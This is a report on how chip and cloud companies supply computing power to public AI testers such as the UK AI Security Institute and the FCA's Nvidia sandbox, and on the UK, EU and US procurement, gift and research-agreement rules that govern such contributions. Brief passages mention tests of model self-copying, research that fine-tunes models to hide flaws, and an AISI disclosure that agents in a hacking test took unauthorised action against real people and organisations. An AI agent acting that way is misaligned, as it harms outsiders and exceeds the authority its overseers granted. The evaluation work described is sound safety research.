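# Chip and cloud companies as partners in public AI testing

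## Why public AI testing needs outside computing power

Public AI testing is the testing of artificial-intelligence systems by a government body, or by firms and researchers it supports. It takes computing power, or "compute", which is usually measured in hours of use of specialised chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics but also suit the arithmetic inside an AI model. A public body can buy GPUs or rent them from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use the machines in its data centres over the internet. The body can also accept a contribution from a company, often as compute credits, an allowance it can spend only on that company's services.

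Owning hardware costs more than renting it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that even AI developers often rent, because a data centre costs a great deal up front and large operators benefit from economies of scale. A public body's demand is also likely to come in bursts, for instance in the weeks before a developer releases a model, so chips bought for the peak would sit idle afterwards. They would also become outdated quickly. According to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

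### Three activities that share a name

Governments use "testing" to mean sandboxes, the work of safety institutes and, more loosely, the research that public safety funds pay for. These activities use computing power differently.

A sandbox is a controlled environment in which firms or agencies try out AI systems, often with a regulator's guidance. The UK's financial regulator runs one with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. A bank might use a sandbox to test a new fraud-detection tool on realistic data before any customer depends on it. How much computing power the bank needs depends on how the tool works. If it only sends requests to an existing model, the bank just pays for those requests. To adapt a model to its own field, the bank has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning usually needs more computing power than any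 other step in a sandbox, because the chips must repeatedly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and hold much more in memory than they need for running it. Hosting the sandbox takes mostly ordinary servers and storage.

A safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best known. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking skills, chemistry and biology, and "autonomy", which includes a model's ability to copy itself across computers.

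Running the model uses most of the computing power in these tests. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task step by step, typing commands and reading the results. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the evaluator limits how many an agent may use per attempt. Until late 2025, a low limit made little difference because most models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that this had changed. AISI and the security firm Irregular let models run for much longer than usual, in AISI's case up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required twice as many tokens as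 the one before.

A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how token use grows with the length of a task. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the study compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely around that trend.

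An institute that cannot afford long test runs will therefore tend to underestimate models. AISI estimated that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimated the same chance for tasks that take about 14 hours. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

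Test runs have been fairly cheap so far. AISI put the average run at about $10 under the 50-million-token limit and the most expensive at under $60, with most of the expense coming from the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost $7,800 per model. Week-long tasks would cost far more. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a billion would cost $1,200, and the same 780 attempts at a billion tokens each would cost about $940,000 per model. This is a rough calculation, and falling token prices would lower the total. Evaluators are also trying to reduce costs. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough.

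The hardware used to test a model depends on whether its weights are public. When a developer keeps the weights private, the model normally runs on hardware that the developer owns or rents, and the institute connects to it remotely, often under a testing agreement. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an institute can run it on GPUs of its own choosing. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, in July 2026. An institute can also fine-tune an open-weight model. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of the training of protein-design models worked as a safeguard, but that the protection did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

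Testing also requires a secure environment. Software engineers also use the word "sandbox" for this, meaning a sealed-off set of programs and machines that is supposed to keep an agent away from everything else. It needs many simulated computers and careful monitoring, but comparatively few GPUs. The stakes are still high. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and on 1 October it described changes to its security. Every run also produces a transcript that must be stored and checked. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts in one case study, many of them dozens of pages long. When evaluators use another model to read the transcripts, they need more computing power.

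Public research funds pay outside scientists to find better ways of testing and controlling AI. One of them, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. A grant holder might train a small model from scratch, or fine-tune an open one to hide a flaw and then test whether a detection method finds it. Training and fine-tuning normally need the most computing power. They also require access to the model's weights and to GPUs that the researcher controls, sometimes for weeks, which buying answers from a developer's service does not provide. A purely theoretical project may need almost no computing power.

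### From chip maker to tester

Computing power usually passes through several organisations before it reaches a tester. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs GPUs and sells them to a cloud provider, which installs them in data centres and rents them out. A platform operator may then take some of that capacity and add accounts, data sets, software and security rules, so that users can start work without building these themselves. The public body makes an agreement with the operator, the cloud provider or both, and decides who gets access. It may therefore depend on three companies while having a contract with only one. The tester may be a start-up in a sandbox, an institute's engineer or a researcher with a grant. Some arrangements involve fewer companies. A chip maker can deal with a public body directly, and Google and Amazon both design chips and run clouds.

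Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so market share figures are estimates. Analysts convert each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed on paper with that of Nvidia's H100, the GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Real performance can differ, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five makers. Google came next with 976,000.

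Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together took 61% of that spending, down from 63% the year before (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

| Company | AI computing power shipped, Q4 2025 | Cloud spending, Q3 2026 |
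|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5% | not listed |
| Google | about 22% | 16% |
| AMD | about 5% | not listed |
| Amazon | about 5% | 26% |
| Huawei | about 3% | about 1% |
| Microsoft | not counted | 19% |
| Oracle | not counted | 4% |
| Alibaba | not counted | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | not counted | 3% |
| Anthropic | not counted | 2% |
| CoreWeave | not counted | 2% |

The chip column is already becoming outdated. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

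The cloud column includes storage, databases and everything else that businesses rent, so ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who could supply computing power for a test. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Of the five American companies, only Meta is not a major cloud company.

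Public testers are small customers in this market. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding in February.

### Four roles in one company

A company that supplies computing power to public testers may have other dealings with them. It may fund a testing or research programme by giving money, credits or staff time. It may also develop models that the same public body evaluates. The state that accepts its help also regulates it.

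Microsoft holds several roles at once. It is the second-largest cloud provider and a shareholder in OpenAI, whose models AISI tests. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. Google's position is similar, except that its model developer, Google DeepMind, is part of the company. DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with AISI in December 2025. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and supply most of its computing power. Heim and colleagues list laws on data protection, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material that already apply to cloud companies, and in 2024 they noted inquiries by the US and UK competition authorities into the companies' ties with AI developers.

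Companies' roles also change. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which acquired the model developer xAI, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors in building models. A public body seeking a supplier with no models of its own therefore has fewer large companies to choose from than the cloud rankings suggest, and the supplier it chooses may not stay neutral for the whole contract.

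This raises three questions, though none of it is evidence that any company has distorted a test result. The first concerns conflicts of interest, and asks whether a company that supplies or pays for a test can influence what the test covers, or what the public body publishes, when the outcome affects its own business. The second is whether lock-in, where leaving a supplier would cost more than staying, could stop a public body from moving its tests if a better offer came along or the supplier withdrew. The third is how much oversight information reaches the supplier, the state and the public. Oversight information means the test methods, results, model access and records of computing use that a supervisor needs to judge AI systems and companies.

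## The legal forms of a supplier's contribution

A company can sell computing power to a public tester, donate it, or agree to something in between, and the legal form largely determines what outsiders can learn about the arrangement. A sale normally produces a public notice with a price, while a gift may appear only in a department's own register. In UK and EU law, the classification depends largely on whether the public body owes the supplier anything in return, so an arrangement can count as a gift even if the company expects to profit from it.

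### Competition and direct award

In a competitive purchase, the public body publishes what it needs and how it will score bids, then chooses among the companies that apply. The winner gets payment and a contract it can enforce. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which includes AISI, began this process in November 2025. Its *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) announced talks with suppliers ahead of buying cloud capacity for the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power for researchers. Competition also gives rivals a reason to watch the buyer. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Covered Procurement* (2024) explains that, under UK law, a supplier can seek a legal remedy if the buyer broke the rules and the supplier suffered loss, or risked suffering it, as a result.

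The law also lets a department choose a supplier without competition in limited circumstances, known as a direct award, but the department must give its reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) is a notice for £720,000 of work on the International AI Safety Report, which AISI supports as secretariat. The department chose Mila, a Canadian research institute, because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, worked there and the writers had to answer to him. It published the notice on 23 April 2025, eight days before the earliest date for signing, so a competitor had some time to object. According to the notice, officials had also prepared a conflicts assessment, as Part 5 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires.

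### Framework orders and the Advai notice

Most of AISI's recorded small purchases took quicker routes. Under a framework, a central purchasing body vets suppliers and settles the basic terms once. Departments then place individual orders, known as call-offs. On G-Cloud, the UK government's framework for cloud services, the buyer searches the listings, compares them and picks one. Another purchasing system, for AI services, lets buyers invite bids from the companies on its list. AISI used it to find a research and evaluations partner. The notice on Find a Tender, the government site for larger contracts, lists the scoring weights as 70% for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value.

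A small G-Cloud order shows what such a record contains. BEIS's *AI Safety Institute* (2023) is an award notice for "Research Evaluation & Compute Capacity", published on 20 December 2023 on Contracts Finder, the government's site for smaller contracts, and copied by the tender-tracking site BidStats. It gives the following details:

- The supplier was Advai, a London company that tests AI systems.
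- The price was £30,000.
- The work ran from 5 to 30 December 2023.
- The order came under the cloud-hosting part of G-Cloud 13.
- A redacted copy of the contract accompanied the notice.

Anyone can learn who received how much, and when, but it is much less clear what the money bought. The title mentions both evaluation and computing capacity, the framework category is cloud hosting, and the product code is for software and information systems. The notice does not split the £30,000 between testing and computing power, give a number of GPU hours or name any cloud company supplying Advai. If all the money had gone on GPUs at an assumed £3 an hour, it would have paid for 10,000 hours, or about 17 GPUs running continuously for 25 days. If most of it paid for Advai's staff, it could have bought very little computing power.

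The notice lists the buyer as BEIS, a business department that the government had broken up ten months earlier, so someone searching under the science department's name could miss the notice.

Advai had also worked for the government before. Contracts Finder (2023) lists a £122,870 direct award to the company that September for AI safety research "regarding a unique capability Advai have". That contract ended on 20 November, two weeks before the G-Cloud order began. The two notices do not show whether the second job continued the first.

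Other AISI records contain inconsistent figures or were published late. A notice on Contracts Finder (2024) covers hacking evaluations and safeguards work by Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular. Officials raised the price by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, when they extended the contract. The top of the notice shows the new price, but the award section still shows the old one. Late publication can be a bigger problem. In October 2024, AISI awarded a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The contract ended in March 2025, but the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) has a publication date of 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award.

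Published contracts often include the order form, which can add detail. The form for the AI purchasing system has a field for key subcontractors, which might name a cloud provider behind the main supplier. In one of the science department's orders on Contracts Finder, that field reads "N/A". Officials have also blacked out the names of the supplier's representatives, and a separate schedule covers commercially sensitive information.

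In a January 2025 notice titled *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology told suppliers that it was also considering a separate purchasing framework for AISI's research on advanced AI. Such a framework could make orders quicker and group them under one heading, but it would not by itself show how much computing power each order included.

### When a free service falls outside procurement law

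All these purchases leave records because they are contracts that the public body pays for. The *Procurement Act 2023* defines a public contract as one for the supply, "for pecuniary interest", of goods, services or works to a public body, if its value reaches a set threshold and no exemption applies. Frameworks and concessions above the threshold also count. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance expressions and definitions* (2024) shows that the definition of smaller supply contracts also includes the phrase "for pecuniary interest". A truly free supply therefore falls outside the rules for both large and small contracts.

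The EU's procurement law, Directive 2014/24/EU, uses almost the same definition, which was tested in a dispute over a bid of zero euros. In 2018 Slovenia's interior ministry invited bids for two years' access to a legal database, which it valued at €39,959. Two companies bid for the part in dispute, and one, Tax-Fin-Lex, asked for nothing because it hoped the job would bring new users and a reference for later bids. The ministry rejected its offer over the price and chose the other company. Tax-Fin-Lex challenged the decision, and the Slovenian procurement tribunal asked the EU's Court of Justice whether access to a new market could count as payment.

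The answer in the Court of Justice's *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020) ruling was no. The judges reasoned in three steps:

1. A contract for pecuniary interest is an exchange, in which each side promises something in return for what the other provides.
2. The public body's side of the exchange need not be money. Repaying the supplier's costs can be enough, for example. But it must be a binding obligation that the supplier could enforce in court.
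3. New customers and a good reference are too uncertain to qualify. Any winning bidder might gain them, and the public body does not owe them to anyone.

But the ruling did not allow the ministry to reject the bid automatically. The definition only determines which contracts the directive covers, so it cannot be a ground for rejecting an offer. A buyer that receives a zero bid must treat it as a possible "abnormally low tender" and ask the bidder to explain the price. It can reject the bid only if the explanation does not satisfactorily account for the price. A competition can therefore end in something closer to a donation than a public contract, as the Slovenian tribunal had pointed out. The disputed contract was below the directive's €144,000 threshold, but the Court still answered because Slovenian law used the same definition for contracts of any size.

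Whether procurement law covers a supply of computing power depends on what the public body promises in return. Suppose a cloud company gives a safety institute 100,000 GPU hours. If the institute promises nothing, the supply is outside procurement law, even if the company openly hopes to win a paid contract later. If the institute must buy storage from the same company to use the GPUs, that payment is enforceable and the arrangement is probably a contract for pecuniary interest.

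The legal position is less clear if the institute promises information. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 28 May 2020*, Michal Bobek, who advised the Court on the case, wrote that a public body could pay for software "in kind" by supplying data that the developer can use in later products, or by promising regular feedback that helps improve them. He thought either could make the contract one for pecuniary interest if the agreement sets out a clear and enforceable duty. The Court endorsed the paragraphs just before this passage but did not address the passage itself, which remains an opinion.

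Berlin gave Cologne its software for managing fire-service operations free of charge, and each city agreed to share any later improvements with the other. A competing software company objected. In *Informatikgesellschaft für Software-Entwicklung (ISE) mbH v Stadt Köln* (2020), the Court of Justice treated this exchange as a public contract, even though neither city had to develop any improvements. Sanchez-Graells (2022), in *Public procurement and [AI] source code transparency, a (downstream) competition issue*, argues that the case matters for AI services because software supplied for free can affect who can compete for later work on it.

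If Bobek is right, a supplier of free GPUs may have a public contract if it has a contractual right to monthly reports on how they perform, but it does not have one if it merely expects to hear the same things in informal meetings. A public body can therefore stay outside the rules more easily by keeping its promise vague, even when the supplier benefits just as much. The directive forbids buyers from designing a purchase with the intention of avoiding its rules or artificially narrowing competition, but a challenger would have to show that intention.

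UK law may draw the line in a slightly different place. Lewis (2020), in *Meaning of 'contracts for pecuniary interest'*, expected UK courts to follow the ruling and require some identifiable financial benefit from the public body. The 2023 Act has since replaced the regulations he was writing about, but it keeps the key phrase. The Cabinet Office's guidance says the phrase covers contracts "made with profit in mind" and excludes grants, sponsorship and purely compensatory arrangements. On compensation, this is narrower than the EU approach, since the Court of Justice has held that even partial repayment of a supplier's costs can be enough. The guidance is less clear about a company that gives away computing power to win future customers, which has profit in mind but no payment to enforce. Lewis's reading would leave that supply outside the Act, and the guidance's exclusion of sponsorship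 supports his reading.

Bobek also listed reasons to be wary of free bids. The real costs might be hidden in other deals with the same supplier. A free contract could be hard to enforce and end up more expensive than a paid one. Public bodies might also encourage predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out competitors. He thought all these concerns applied equally to a bid of one euro, so he wanted buyers to examine zero bids the same way they would examine one-euro bids, instead of banning them.

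### Free supply and the UK's gift rules

A supplier can give a tester free computing power through a contractor the public body already pays. For example, the financial regulator's sandbox with Nvidia runs on a platform from the contractor NayaOne. In such an arrangement, the chip maker and the contractor can agree on terms between themselves, and the public body decides whether to accept the result. The chip maker may gain users for its products and public association with a regulator. The contractor's contract leaves a procurement record, but the contract price may not reflect the value of anything the chip maker adds for free.

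A supplier that offers compute credits normally decides how much to give, how long the credits last and which services they cover. The public body or researcher decides whether to accept them and what to run. AWS, for example, has offered credits to researchers supported by the Alignment Project. The supplier gains a user who learns its tools and may stay on as a paying customer. Credits are hard to value. Suppose a company issues credits worth £1 million at its list prices, a competitor would have rented out the same capacity for £600,000, and providing it costs the company an extra £300,000. An announcement could truthfully use the £1 million figure, although the recipient has saved only £600,000.

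HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets the rules for UK departments that receive something free. It defines a gift as something given voluntarily, without preconditions or any expectation of return, but tells departments to treat donations, sponsorship and contributions as gifts too. The wider wording covers companies that sponsor a testing programme in the hope of some benefit, as most would. Departments must keep a register of the gifts they receive, recording each one's estimated value and what happened to it. They need not mention these gifts in their accounts unless they or the Treasury see a special need to tell Parliament.

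The rules are much stricter for gifts that departments make. To give away something worth more than £300,000, a department needs Treasury approval and must normally notify the House of Commons at least fourteen sitting days in advance. It must then list the gift individually in its accounts. When a department sells an asset below market value, the Treasury also counts the discount as a gift. By the same logic, a deep discount on cloud services would be partly a gift to the department, but the guidance sets out this calculation only for assets that departments sell.

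Applying stricter rules to gifts a department makes than to gifts it receives makes sense if the main worry is officials giving away public property. It works less well when the giver might gain influence over a public test. A department has to tell Parliament before giving a company £400,000 of equipment, but if it accepts £4 million of free computing power from a company it supervises, it has to record the gift in a register, which the guidance does not require it to publish. The £30,000 Advai order left a more detailed public record than the rules guarantee for such a donation.

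The Treasury tells a department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, to consider future costs, harm to competition and propriety before accepting a free service. The Treasury also warns in its guidance that the supplier could withdraw the service or become insolvent, leaving the department under pressure to start paying for it, and that the supplier could gain an advantage in the next competition by already being in place. A free offer can still need Treasury consent if it is novel, contentious or likely to set a precedent. But these duties depend on officials' judgement, and outsiders get nothing comparable to a contract notice.

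### Gifts, voluntary services and research agreements in the United States

Congress controls federal spending in the US, and an agency that accepted money or equipment from a company could do more than Congress had funded. An agency therefore generally needs a statute that allows it to accept gifts. Without one, officials who receive money for the government must pass it on to the Treasury. A statute lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts of property that help the department's work. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, so it might be able to receive donated GPUs this way.

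Free cloud access, however, is a service, so a different rule applies. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from accepting voluntary services unless a law authorises them or an emergency threatens life or property. Congress wanted to stop people from working unpaid and then pressing the government for money. Federal lawyers therefore distinguish "voluntary" services from "gratuitous" ones, where the provider agrees in writing and in advance never to claim payment. A cloud company offering free GPU hours could sign such a waiver. This would prevent a later claim for payment, but the company would still have an interest in what the agency tests.

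Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with companies. Both sides can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but only the company can contribute money. A CRADA is not legally a procurement contract, so the laboratory does not have to run a procurement competition. It must still give special consideration to small businesses and prefer companies based in the United States that agree to manufacture there.

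The laboratory's director usually decides whether to sign, although the parent agency can reserve the right to reject or change the agreement. The company can receive licences to inventions from the work, including an option on an exclusive licence in an agreed field, while the government keeps the right to use the inventions. The laboratory must protect the company's trade secrets and can withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work for up to five years. Agencies must also review their staff-conduct rules to address potential conflicts of interest. There is no general duty to publish the agreement, so outsiders may know a partnership exists without knowing what each side has promised.

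Under a CRADA, unlike a UK gift, the company can openly seek something in return, and the two sides must write down their contributions and rights. Under the reasoning in *Tax-Fin-Lex*, binding promises of that kind could turn the supply of free computing power into a public contract. US law allows the exchange under separate rules.

### Pooled funds, consortia and memoranda

A company can also pay into a fund alongside governments and charities. The fund's organisers choose which projects to support, so the company does not have to select researchers or tests. In return it may get public credit, early knowledge of promising research and perhaps some influence over the fund's priorities. The form of the contribution matters as much as its size, because a researcher with a cash grant can rent GPUs from any provider, whereas credits tie the research to the donor's cloud. The public record typically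 includes the funders and the total, but the total can hide each company's share and combine cash with credits valued at list price.

Funds can also add a layer between the public body and the people doing the work, which makes the money harder to trace. AISI's £2.3 million evaluation fund is an example, although it used public money. The contract notice describes the administration of the fund, and the sum presumably includes the money for the outside evaluators. A reader would need a list of the individual payments to trace it further.

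In a consortium, the public body sets the entry conditions, and companies apply or accept an invitation to join. Members typically contribute staff time, software or computing power to shared projects, and in return they join working groups and see draft methods early. NIST used cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) to admit members to the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024. A public membership list shows which companies are involved, but not what or how much each one contributed.

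A memorandum of understanding usually states what both sides intend to do, is signed by senior people, and is not enforceable in court. AISI's memorandum with Google DeepMind and its partnership with Microsoft show that a testing body finds such cooperation useful. A supplier may gain regular contact with the evaluators and the standing of a government partner. Under the test in *Tax-Fin-Lex*, a memorandum that creates no binding duties is not a public contract, however valuable the cooperation is to either side. But if the text obliges a public body to provide data or feedback in return for computing power, a court could still find an exchange, whatever the document is called.

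Public bodies can publish more than they must, and some release the full text of a memorandum. For each route, the table shows what the rules require and what a typical public record contains.

| Route | Competition | Published price | Published terms | Conflict checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive purchase | Open to the market | Yes | Notices, tender documents and sometimes a redacted contract | UK: formal assessment above the threshold |
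| Direct award | None, but the buyer must give reasons | Yes | Notice with the justification | UK: formal assessment above the threshold |
| Framework call-off | Bids from listed suppliers or choice from a catalogue | Usually the total | Standard terms and sometimes a redacted order form | UK: formal assessment above the threshold |
| Free supply through a contractor | Only for the contractor's own contract | Contractor's price, not the value of the free part | Contractor's terms, but not necessarily those between the companies | Procurement checks on the contractor; UK propriety review if a department accepts a free service |
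| Compute credits | Not required if truly free | Sometimes a headline value | Often only the supplier's general terms | UK: propriety review if a department is the recipient |
| Pooled fund | None among donors | Often a total, not always each share | Fund rules, if the organisers release them | Depends on the fund |
| Consortium membership | Open call or invitation | Rarely a value for each contribution | Member list and sometimes a model agreement | Depends on the consortium; US staff-conduct rules under a CRADA |
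| CRADA | No procurement competition | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish | US staff-conduct rules |
| Non-binding memorandum | None required | Usually none | Full text or only an announcement | No procurement-law assessment |

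## The UK financial regulator's sandbox with Nvidia

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, runs a Supercharged Sandbox where selected firms build and test AI tools on Nvidia's technology. The FCA bought the underlying platform through an open competition and published the price. Nvidia's software, and later access to Anthropic's Claude models, came through partnerships that the FCA announced without giving a price.

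The programme is an upgrade of the FCA's Digital Sandbox, an online testing environment that runs on a platform from the London company NayaOne. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced Nvidia's involvement in a speech at London Tech Week, *Supercharging the digital sandbox* (2025). She said the upgrade was for start-ups and other firms without their own AI infrastructure.

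### What each party contributes

The FCA chooses the participants, gives them a coordinator and arranges mentors from the industry. NayaOne's platform provides project spaces, development tools and synthetic data sets, artificial records that imitate real ones. A firm can use the data to test a fraud detector without handling customer information.

Nvidia's main contribution is AI Enterprise, a suite of software for building and running AI systems. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* participation pack for 2025, the suite covers data preparation, model building, fine-tuning, agents and retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers. A firm could therefore use Nvidia's software at almost every stage of a prototype. Rusu said participants would also get Nvidia's training courses and recorded conference talks, and could make contacts in its "wider ecosystem".

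Rathbone, a participant, writes in *Our Experience from the FCA AI Supercharged Sandbox* that the first cohort's GPUs were in reserved machines on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The FCA's announcements do not name AWS as the host. The FCA also promised "NVIDIA accelerated computing", which could suggest that Nvidia supplied the machines. Rathbone does not say who paid Amazon, and his account does not cover the second cohort.

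Anthropic joined for the second cohort. The FCA announced that participants would have access to Claude, the programming tool Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026) reported this on 22 July, nine days after the cohort began.

| Party | Contribution | Cohorts | Price in the public record |
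|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Selection, coordination and regulatory guidance | Both | Not stated |
| NayaOne | Platform, development tools and data sets | Both | £1,023,660 for the first three years |
| Nvidia | AI Enterprise software, training and contacts | Both | None found |
| AWS | Machines with GPUs, according to one participant | First; second not confirmed | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Second | Not stated |

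### From application to demo day

The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants (about 17%) in 2025 and 21 of 199 (about 11%) in 2026, according to its *Supercharged Sandbox* page. Applications for the second round closed on 1 June, seven weeks before the news about Anthropic, so access to Claude probably does not explain the increase in applications.

An FCA panel judged the first round. The current criteria include whether the idea is new, whether the firm can test it in the time available and whether it could benefit consumers, firms or markets. Applicants must also explain what computing power they need and why they need the sandbox rather than more general support. None of the published criteria concerns an applicant's ties to a technology supplier.

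The FCA's list of accepted firms for 2026 has 19 entries, although the cohort has 21 organisations. It includes the pension provider Scottish Widows, the payments company TrueLayer and the charity Money Advice Trust, along with many smaller companies. One entry is "Ubyx, partnering with Amazon". Even if the FCA counts Amazon separately, one organisation is missing from the list.

Firms in the first cohort worked on personalised financial guidance, help for vulnerable customers, access to financial products and detecting financial crime. The second cohort has added payments that AI agents make on a customer's behalf, and tools for controlling how firms use AI. These are early prototypes. Firms with a product closer to launch can apply to a separate FCA service, AI Live Testing, which helps them prepare to use the product with real customers.

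By Rathbone's account, his team was building an application in which AI agents had to follow compliance rules, and it wanted to know whether the rules held up in unusual cases. The team had a Linux machine that kept its files for the whole programme, but it had to reserve GPU sessions in advance and stay within a fixed budget for them. Anything it installed on the GPU machine disappeared when the session ended.

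Setting up that machine by hand took about 30 minutes each time, so the team wrote a script that did it in a few minutes. The script installed the software, downloaded the AI models and connected the GPU machine to the rest of the application. Rathbone argued that this was worth the effort because a team that loses half an hour per session runs fewer tests and finds fewer problems. How a sandbox rations its GPUs can therefore affect what a firm learns, even if nobody interferes with a test. Rathbone called the budget "generous" and recommended the programme to other firms.

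The FCA expected each first-cohort firm to finish by submitting a testing report with a short video and presenting its work at a demo day. The audience included regulators and "industry sponsors". One of the FCA's stated goals was to gather technical and regulatory knowledge for future AI policy, so the reports could be useful beyond the firms that wrote them.

The FCA has posted a video of the showcase and a summary of the first cohort's projects, but a web search found no report on the outcomes. The published material does not show how many prototypes worked, failed or reached customers. The second cohort's showcase was due on 25 and 26 November 2026, and the firms in that cohort keep their access until 31 December.

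The firms in the sandbox are testing their own products, unlike a safety institute, which evaluates a developer's model. The sandbox does not produce a public verdict on Nvidia's software or on Claude. A supplier's commercial interest is more likely to be in which tools firms learn to use and what the FCA comes to regard as normal practice.

### The paid platform and the unpriced partnership

NayaOne won its contract in 2022 against two other bidders. The FCA's notice, *Provision of a Digital Test Envionment* [sic] (2022), gives a price of £1,023,660 before tax for three years, or about £341,000 a year. It also lists two optional one-year extensions at £323,200 each, which would bring the total to £1,670,060. Cost made up 40% of each bidder's score. The other 60% covered 13 features of the platform, of which the data marketplace had the largest share, at 8.5%.

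Those features did not include computing power for AI. The FCA's May 2022 tender asked for a secure environment where firms with early ideas could use data and run experiments, and it did not mention GPUs or AI. The award record indicates that NayaOne was unlikely to subcontract any of the work. The FCA and NayaOne had fixed the price of the extensions about three years before the sandbox gained GPUs, so the price is not evidence of who paid for the GPUs.

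The FCA's entry on Contracts Finder lists the contract's first term as 6 October 2022 to 5 October 2025. The first Supercharged cohort ran from 30 September 2025 to 9 January 2026, so the term ended five days into the programme. NayaOne has continued to provide the platform, so the FCA must have extended or replaced the contract.

A web search found no notice of either, though one may exist in the procurement database. UK buyers generally do not have to publish a new notice when they take up an option they have already announced, which could explain why the search found none. If the FCA did rely on the options, it would have needed both, because the first extra year would have ended on 5 October 2026, almost three months before the end of the second cohort.

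Nvidia's technology was on NayaOne's platform before the FCA announced its partnership. In an October press release, eight months before Rusu's speech, NayaOne (2024) told banks and other customers that it had built AI Enterprise into its commercial sandbox. Rusu said that the FCA was working with NayaOne to bring Nvidia's tools to participants, so the software may have reached the FCA through an existing deal between NayaOne and Nvidia. Neither the speech nor the press release gives the terms.

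A search found no agreement, price or freedom-of-information release covering Nvidia's contribution. The FCA's announcement about Anthropic gives no price or terms either. Nvidia may have donated its software, discounted it or charged NayaOne the normal rate. Nvidia, NayaOne or the FCA may have paid the AWS bill, or Amazon may have waived it. If a company gave its services free and the FCA owed it nothing in return, procurement law probably did not require a notice.

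The FCA has not stated how many hours of computing the firms used, but they may have needed little. If each of the 22 firms in the first cohort used one GPU for 20 hours a week over 14 weeks, at an assumed £3 an hour, the total would have been about £18,500, which NayaOne might have absorbed within its existing price. With eight GPUs per session, the total would have been about £148,000, or more than two-fifths of the contract's yearly cost, and someone would probably have had to pay extra.

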